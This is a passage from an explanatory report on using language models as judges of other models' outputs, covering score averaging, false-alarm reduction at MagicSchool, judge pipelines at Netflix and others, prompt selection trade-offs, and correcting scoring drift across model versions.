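The average of eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini was considerably more accurate than a single score from GPT-5.4 and cost 20% more. Averaging helped smaller models more, raising accuracy by 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores, so a team on a tight budget can stop at three.

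These costs assume that one request returns all eight scores and that the provider charges for the input only once, so eight GPT-5.4 scores cost five times as much as one. If the provider charged for the input every time, they would cost eight times as much, and eight GPT-5.4 mini scores would cost roughly twice the baseline. The gap between the two ways of charging would be wider for inputs longer than the benchmark's short examples.

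The accuracy gain also depends on how ties are scored. GPT-5.4's single scores tied on 20.4% of questions and its eight-score averages on 4.5%, and every tie counted as wrong. With half credit for ties, accuracy would rise only from 81.9% to 83.8%, a gain of about 2 points instead of 9.8. Half credit is generous, because some ties involve three answers or leave out the right one, so the true gain is probably between these two figures. A shop that would otherwise pick at random between tied replies would gain less from averaging than the table suggests.

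Adding criteria to the prompt, by contrast, left the variation between runs almost unchanged (an average standard deviation of 0.31 points, compared with 0.32) but made the judge more accurate at separating good answers from bad ones. Criteria did not always help, though. With eight scores per answer, they lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%.

Lail and Markham also tested whether variation between runs could identify a judge's mistakes. They hoped to send uncertain answers to a larger model and save money on the rest. Variation turned out to be a weak signal. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect judgment, the incorrect one had the higher variance only about 60% of the time. None of their routing schemes beat averaging eight scores and adding criteria. They call the gains that held up "noise control, not new judgment", which fairly describes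 the averaging.

### Hidden probabilities and expensive calls

Reading the distribution takes the least computation of these methods, but many providers restrict access to it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that a commercial API returns only the 20 most probable tokens.

That is enough for a five-point scale or a pass/fail flag, but it can cut off part of the distribution on a 100-point scale. For a flag, the average is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* describes a sampled verdict as a one-bit version of this number. A shop that stores the probability can rank its replies by risk and change the threshold later without running the judge again.

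When the provider hides all the probabilities, sampling is the only way to estimate the average. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as GPT-4o's did on the 9-point scale without reasoning, the average of five has a standard error of 0.36 and the average of eight has one of 0.28. Repeated sampling costs less when outputs are short. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that asking an open model for the score before the explanation improved its agreement with human annotations and cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. At that length, 15 scores use about as many output tokens as one explained score, although a team may still have to pay for the input each time.

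Averaging is hardest with models that always reason, because every extra score requires another full chain of thought. Lail and Markham switched reasoning off and did not check whether averaging helps as much with it on. They suggest that reasoning may itself reduce variance, in which case averaging would help less. A team with such a judge can test this on a few hundred labelled replies by comparing the accuracy of a single score with that of three averaged scores.

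Using several different models instead of rerunning one can also cancel errors that a single judge repeats, but a simple average that includes weak judges may do worse than a strong judge alone. When Liu, James and colleagues pooled the distributions of six small models with equal weights, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.304, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge on each dataset. Weights learned from labelled examples raised the correlation to 0.383, but the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant on the original ten test sets. It became significant (p = 0.039) when they added six more.

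A shop with a pass mark can save money by rerunning the judge only on replies that score close to the mark, where another run could change the outcome. If the mark is 4 and scores rarely move by more than a point, a reply that scores 1 will almost certainly fail again. Reruns won't catch a bad reply that the judge scores 5 every time, so the shop should also have people check some of the clear passes.

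## Deployed pipelines and how teams choose a prompt

In a deployed pipeline, someone acts on the judge's verdicts, and the harm from a wrong verdict varies by use. A false flag wastes an analyst's afternoon, while a missed failure may reach customers. The best prompt therefore depends on which of these errors a team can better tolerate.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and student chatbots, and millions of teachers use them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company repaired 21 judges whose flags had become nearly useless. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as unearned praise or a false factual claim, and returns a pass or a fail with a written reason. A failed response goes to an analyst, who may recommend a change to the product, but the judges don't block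 any responses. A separate moderation system alerts teachers in real time.

Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined those failures and confirmed 6% of them, though it may have been too lenient, so some of the unconfirmed failures may have been real. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Analysts had to investigate before they could rule out a change in the chatbots.

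The team replaced single verdicts with panels of up to five runs of the same model and prompt. A panel flags a response only if every run fails it. The runs happen one after another and stop at the first pass, so most responses still need about one call. The team also chose a model for each judge, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most judgments of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for most checks of structure and mathematics.

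The third change softened most of the rubrics. A typical new rubric passes anything that is a matter of opinion, or fails a response only when the fault dominates it. For example, the old rubric for unearned praise failed any response with three praising phrases in a short span, which included a lot of warm but specific feedback on students' work. The new one fails a response only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise visibly displaces the teaching.

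The team used two synthetic test sets to measure the effect. One was a benchmark of 2,482 responses to difficult requests, for measuring how much the judges flagged, and the other was a set of 570 planted severe failures, for checking whether the judges still caught the worst cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
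| Median share of responses flagged per judge | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Planted failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

The two precision figures come from different audits. The team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags but checked all the later ones by hand. This difference hardly matters, because even if the first audit had missed 100 real failures, the old precision would still have been only 3%.

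Most of the judges were less accurate than the overall 49%. Thirty of the 43 correct flags came from the two judges that look for malformed and cut-off responses, and those two made no false flags. The other 19 judges were right on 13 of 58 flags, or 22%. That is still a large improvement for an analyst, who can read 58 flags but not 4,000.

The team made the changes together and can't say exactly how much each contributed, but its records suggest that the rubrics were the main cause. In an early trial on three critical judges, requiring three unanimous runs instead of one run cut flags by about 40%. The judge that checks reading level, one of five that ended up with a single run, still went from flagging 11.3% of responses to none. This would be expected if most of the false alarms were repeatable errors, because requiring unanimity removes only the flags that vary between runs. Extra runs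 can't add correct flags either, so the rise from 24 to 43 must come from the new models and rubrics, or from the difference between the audits.

Five other judges, which each had to check a conversation against its full set of instructions, never became usable. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the benchmark. MagicSchool now prefers to build a separate judge for each important instruction. Work by Liao and colleagues on long rule lists also supports this approach, although their judges became too lenient on long lists, while MagicSchool's flagged too much.

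### What planted failures leave unknown

The judges caught all 570 planted failures, partly because of how the team built the set and chose the judges. The team kept a planted case only if several judge models agreed that it was a failure, and it dropped every borderline case. It then rejected versions of the critical judges that missed any planted failures. Some judges were also tested on very few cases. A judge that caught 12 out of 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5% on similar failures.

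The set did prevent at least one bad decision. The team discarded a softened safety rubric because it passed a reply that answered a student's schoolwork question but ignored clear signs of distress in the same message.

The main gap in the evidence concerns less blatant failures. Nobody labelled the benchmark responses that the judges passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 responses it used to report the results, and they might flag more responses to new requests. Rohlfs and colleagues stopped using samples of real traffic because real failures were too rare to measure, and they rely on user complaints to reveal kinds of failure that the synthetic sets lack.

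The panels also lose some information because each one stops at its first pass. MagicSchool records split verdicts at lower priority, but a response that fails half the time will pass on the first call half the time, and it then looks the same as one that never fails.

### Reports from other companies

Netflix's app shows members a sentence on why they might like a title, and a judge passes or fails each AI-written sentence before it appears. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's own blog post, the system handled hundreds of thousands of sentences a week during a trial, and it discards any that seem doubtful. MagicSchool, by contrast, passes its doubtful cases. Both policies make sense, because leaving out an explanation does Netflix little harm while a misleading one reduces trust, and MagicSchool's scarcest resource is its analysts'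 attention.

People at Netflix rescore about 300 explanations a week, have the judge retuned if it has drifted, and approve every change to the rubric. They also use a second model to check whether the judge failed an explanation for the same reason that human raters gave. This matters because the model that writes the explanations uses the judge's reason to revise them.

A weekly sample of 300 is enough to notice a large drift but not a rare fault. If the sample is random and contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which is 3,000 explanations out of 300,000.

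Netflix's paper, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), describes a five-week test of these explanations on tens of millions of members. The explanations moved viewing toward titles members had not watched before, and browsing led to a play more often. But the comparison group saw no explanations, so the test doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

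An older Netflix judge scores show synopses. sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Netflix's writers needed eight rounds of about 50 synopses each before they read the rubric the same way. Several writers then scored each of about 600 synopses, and a language model merged their scores into one label per synopsis. A summary on daily.dev puts the judge's agreement with the writers above 85%, but some of that could be agreement between two models, since a model produced the final labels. The better evidence is that members were more likely to start a show with a high-scoring synopsis and less likely to abandon it. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* argues for checking judges against user behavior in general, because a judge's score is only a proxy for the outcome a company wants, and the link between the two can weaken.

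The shopping assistant Wizard sends its least certain cases to human reviewers. In *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel*, Shivaram and Kale (2026) report that reviewing 25% of cases this way catches up to 69% of mistakes, while reviewing a random 25% would catch 25%. The 69% figure is probably the best of several results, and Lail and Markham found that variation between runs only weakly predicted a judge's mistakes, so a team should test its own measure of uncertainty before relying on it.

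Some judges miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models assessed AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but flagged less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. MagicSchool's unanimity rule would make such a judge worse, since it can only remove flags. A team needs to know which kind of error its judge tends to make before it copies another company's remedy.

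### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google set out in October 2026. A team should first run the judge several times on the same output and treat large swings as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. Next, it should compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Finally, it should use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models on the same output.

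Verdicts can change even when the rubric is well worded. In Yorke's data, most of the verdicts that changed were close calls, which no rubric will settle completely. Reading a few dozen unstable items should show whether the wording is causing the changes.

Decent evidence supports giving each criterion its own judge. Sunkavalli tested six inexpensive essay judges to see whether this reduced the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the scores for separate skills. Scoring each skill in its own call roughly halved the effect, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Netflix also found that one prompt covering several criteria hurt accuracy.

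The case for running two models is weaker. Google suggests that comparing them can reveal a deteriorating judge without immediate human review. That should work if only one of them changes, but it won't reveal mistakes that both make, and models share many mistakes. In DataRobot's *Judging judges*, an experiment by a company that sells AI software, majority votes of three or five models were no more accurate than a single judge, and all the methods levelled off at about 96% agreement with human labels. A second model is therefore more useful for detecting deterioration than for improving accuracy.

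### Which goal matters for which use

| Use | More important goal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate based on an average | Accuracy | Run noise mostly averages out over hundreds of tests, but leniency toward the new version doesn't |
| Trend monitoring | Consistency, above all between model versions | A constant error leaves the trend intact, while a changed judge looks like a changed product |
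| Safety flags | Accuracy, mainly catching bad outputs | One missed case can do serious harm |
| Model ranking | Accuracy, in the sense of discrimination | Severity cancels out if it is the same for every model |
| Pass mark for individual outputs | Accuracy at the mark, then consistency near it | Averaging can reduce run noise but not severity |

A judge used as a release gate needs to be more consistent if a single failure can block the launch. Suppose a new chatbot has to pass 500 tests, and the judge wrongly fails each good answer 0.2% of the time, independently. It will block about 63% of releases in which every answer is good. Rerunning the failed tests solves this if the false failures vary between runs. If they recur, the team has to correct the rubric or the tests.

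How readily a judge should flag unsafe content depends on what happens after the flag. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, Google's guide for web developers, recommends aiming to catch every toxic slogan and accepting some false flags, because a false flag there causes only a short delay or a human review. That advice is right while reviewers can keep up. At MagicSchool they couldn't, and an analyst who has read 160 false alarms for every real failure is likely to miss the next real one. Rohlfs and colleagues say their unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that decides what students see.

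A judge that passes or fails individual outputs must be consistent as well as accurate on average. Otherwise, an applicant's essay can fail because of random variation in the judge's scores, which is unfair to the applicant.

### Ten thousand outputs and two prompts

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are bad. A cautious judge prompt catches 70 of these and wrongly flags 99 good outputs. A sensitive prompt catches 90 and wrongly flags 495.

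Across repeated runs, the sensitive prompt flags 99 good outputs every time and another 792 half the time, for an average of 99 + 396 = 495 per run. It flags 80 bad outputs every time and the other 20 half the time, for an average of 90 per run.

If the sensitive prompt flags an output only when three runs all fail it, an output that fails half the time has a 1/8 chance of being flagged. False flags drop to 99 + 792/8 = 198, and catches drop to 80 + 20/8 = 82.5. The table adds two other rules for the same prompt.

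| Prompt and rule | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, one run | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Sensitive, one run | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Sensitive, all of three runs fail | 82.5 | 198 | 29% |
| Sensitive, all of five runs fail | 80.6 | 124 | 39% |
| Sensitive, any of three runs fails | 97.5 | 792 | 11% |

The best setup depends on how many false flags a team would accept to catch one more bad output. Switching from the cautious prompt to the sensitive one with three unanimous runs adds 99 false flags and 12.5 catches, or about 8 false flags per extra catch. Switching from there to a single run of the sensitive prompt adds 297 false flags and 7.5 catches, or about 40 per extra catch. A team that would accept 20 false flags per extra catch should therefore use the unanimous panel, preferably with five runs rather than three. A team that would accept 100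 should flag an output if any run fails it.

The usual accuracy measures already assign relative weights to misses and false flags. Raw accuracy counts them equally, so the cautious prompt scores higher (98.7% to 95.0%). With 99 good outputs for every bad one, balanced accuracy counts a miss as heavily as 99 false flags, so the sensitive prompt scores higher (92.5% to 84.5%). Neither weighting is likely to match how much each error matters to the team.

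The sensitive prompt flags 99 good outputs every time, so taking more votes does not remove those flags. The team has to edit the rubric instead, as MagicSchool did. An edited rubric can also miss bad outputs that the original caught, so it needs the same test.

The panel needs few extra calls if it stops at the first pass. About 90% of the outputs never fail, so they need only one call each. Over all 10,000 outputs, the three-run rule averages 1.1 calls per output.

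### A procedure for choosing

A team can choose between judge prompts in five steps.

1. Label a sample of outputs. When two prompts give the same verdict on an output, it counts equally for both, so the outputs on which they differ are the ones worth labelling first. The team should add a random sample of outputs that both prompts pass, and some planted failures.
2. Run each prompt at least three times on the sample. Count the bad outputs it catches, the good ones it flags, and the verdicts that change from run to run.
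3. Set a minimum for consistency, in terms of final decisions. The shop might require that two complete rounds of judging disagree on no more than 2% of outputs.
4. Among the prompts that meet the minimum, choose the one whose errors cost least.
5. Keep part of the labelled sample and rescore it regularly.

When bad outputs are rare, it is hard to find enough of them to label. A random sample of 500 outputs from the example would contain about five bad ones. A sample of 500 that the sensitive prompt passed would probably contain one or none. Even if it contained none, up to 0.6% of all 9,415 passes, or 56 outputs, could still be bad. If 56 were bad, the prompt would be catching only 61% of the bad outputs. Planted failures can help measure how many the prompt catches, but only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

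Adding extra failures to the sample also causes a problem, because it inflates precision. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests a starter set of 10 good outputs and 20 bad ones, some obvious and some subtle. Such a set is a sensible way to find out what a judge misses, but the cautious prompt would score a precision of about 99% on it, compared with 41% on the chatbot's real outputs. To measure precision, teams need a sample with the real mix of good and bad outputs, or a calculation that corrects for the difference.

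The consistency minimum should apply to the verdict that the team uses, after any voting. With one run of the sensitive prompt, two rounds would disagree on 4.1% of the outputs. With three runs, they would disagree on 1.8%, whether a flag requires all three runs to fail or only one. Both three-run rules meet the 2% requirement, but the first catches 82.5 bad outputs and the second catches 97.5. Because the two rules are equally consistent, the team considers costs in the fourth step.

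Chrome for Developers sets a stricter standard, requiring completely stable verdicts over repeated runs. This is probably too strict for close calls. It would rule out the sensitive prompt, but a prompt that passes every output would meet it.

### Checklists and expert labels

Norman and colleagues end their study of 21 judges with a five-step checklist. A team should report kappa as the main figure, show the judge each pair in both orders, and repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0. It should use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, the team should also check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable. Caching needs to be off for the repeats, because cached answers would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

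The last step would rule out two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the limit is generous, because a judge could pick the first answer 60% of the time and still meet it.

This checklist is mainly for choosing a model for pairwise comparisons. It doesn't cover how serious each error is or how well the judge does on the team's own outputs. Both prompts in the example could satisfy the parts that apply to pass/fail flags. A team can use the checklist to narrow down the models, then use its own labelled outputs to choose the prompt.

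hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends getting labels from the one person whose judgment matters most to the product, such as the head of customer service for a support chatbot. This expert marks each output pass or fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The guide suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. It advises against scores from 1 to 5 because it is unclear how to act on a 3.

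Chrome for Developers prefers to have three experts label 30 to 50 outputs, with the majority verdict used as the label for each. It warns that a judge built on one person's labels inherits that person's biases. The experts revise the rubric until their agreement, measured by kappa, reaches 0.61.

The disagreement is partly about what the labels are for. One expert can quickly give a small company a single standard, and if that person decides what is acceptable, agreement with their verdicts is the accuracy the company wants. But one set of labels can't show whether a mismatch is the judge's error or the expert's. A reasonable compromise, which the Chrome guide describes, is to have a second expert check a small part of the labels. If there is no second expert, the first can relabel a random tenth of the outputs a week later without seeing the old labels.

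A team with pass/fail labels can still use a judge that produces a probability or an averaged score, and use the labels to set the passing threshold.

Small samples limit all of this advice. If 20 of the labelled outputs are failures and the judge catches every one, it could still miss up to 17% of similar failures. Thirty labels are enough to identify a bad prompt but too few to tell which of two good prompts is better.

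### Anchors and version changes

Even a well-chosen prompt can produce scores that are too low for a fixed pass mark, and a model update can make it a poor choice. Sunkavalli tested a remedy for each problem on the Brazilian essays.

To correct a judge's severity, a team uses anchors, which are essays that people have already scored. The team runs the judge on them, calculates its average offset from the human scores, and subtracts that offset from all later scores. Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make such decisions alone.

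Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors. The typical error, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to the anchors instead of subtracting one number brought it to 154. The remaining error is mainly item-specific error and error in the human scores.

Teams can detect a scoring shift after a model update by having the old and new versions score the same essays and testing whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 133 points. A school that switched between these versions from one year to the next would have seen its scores fall steeply even if its students wrote just as well. Correcting each version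 with its own 100 anchors removed almost all of this false decline, leaving an error of at most about 13 points in 95% of cases.

The fifth change, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, was only 19 points. If the difference between versions varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 points, the low end of what Sunkavalli measured, the standard error is 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100. A shift of 19 points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance with 20 essays but clear with 100. A team should decide what size of shift would matter to it before choosing how many outputs to rescore. It should also save the old scores, because the old version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did during this study.

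A check of this size would have shown immediately that the judge upgrade caused MagicSchool's bad day. If the factual-accuracy judge had passed 19 of 20 saved responses the day before the upgrade and only two after it, nobody would have needed to investigate the chatbots. The same check would not reveal a tenfold rise in a flag rate of 0.04%, since 20 ordinary responses would almost certainly show no flags before or after. For rare flags, the saved set should consist of known failures and good outputs that earlier versions flagged by mistake, because the judge's verdicts on these are the most likely to change.
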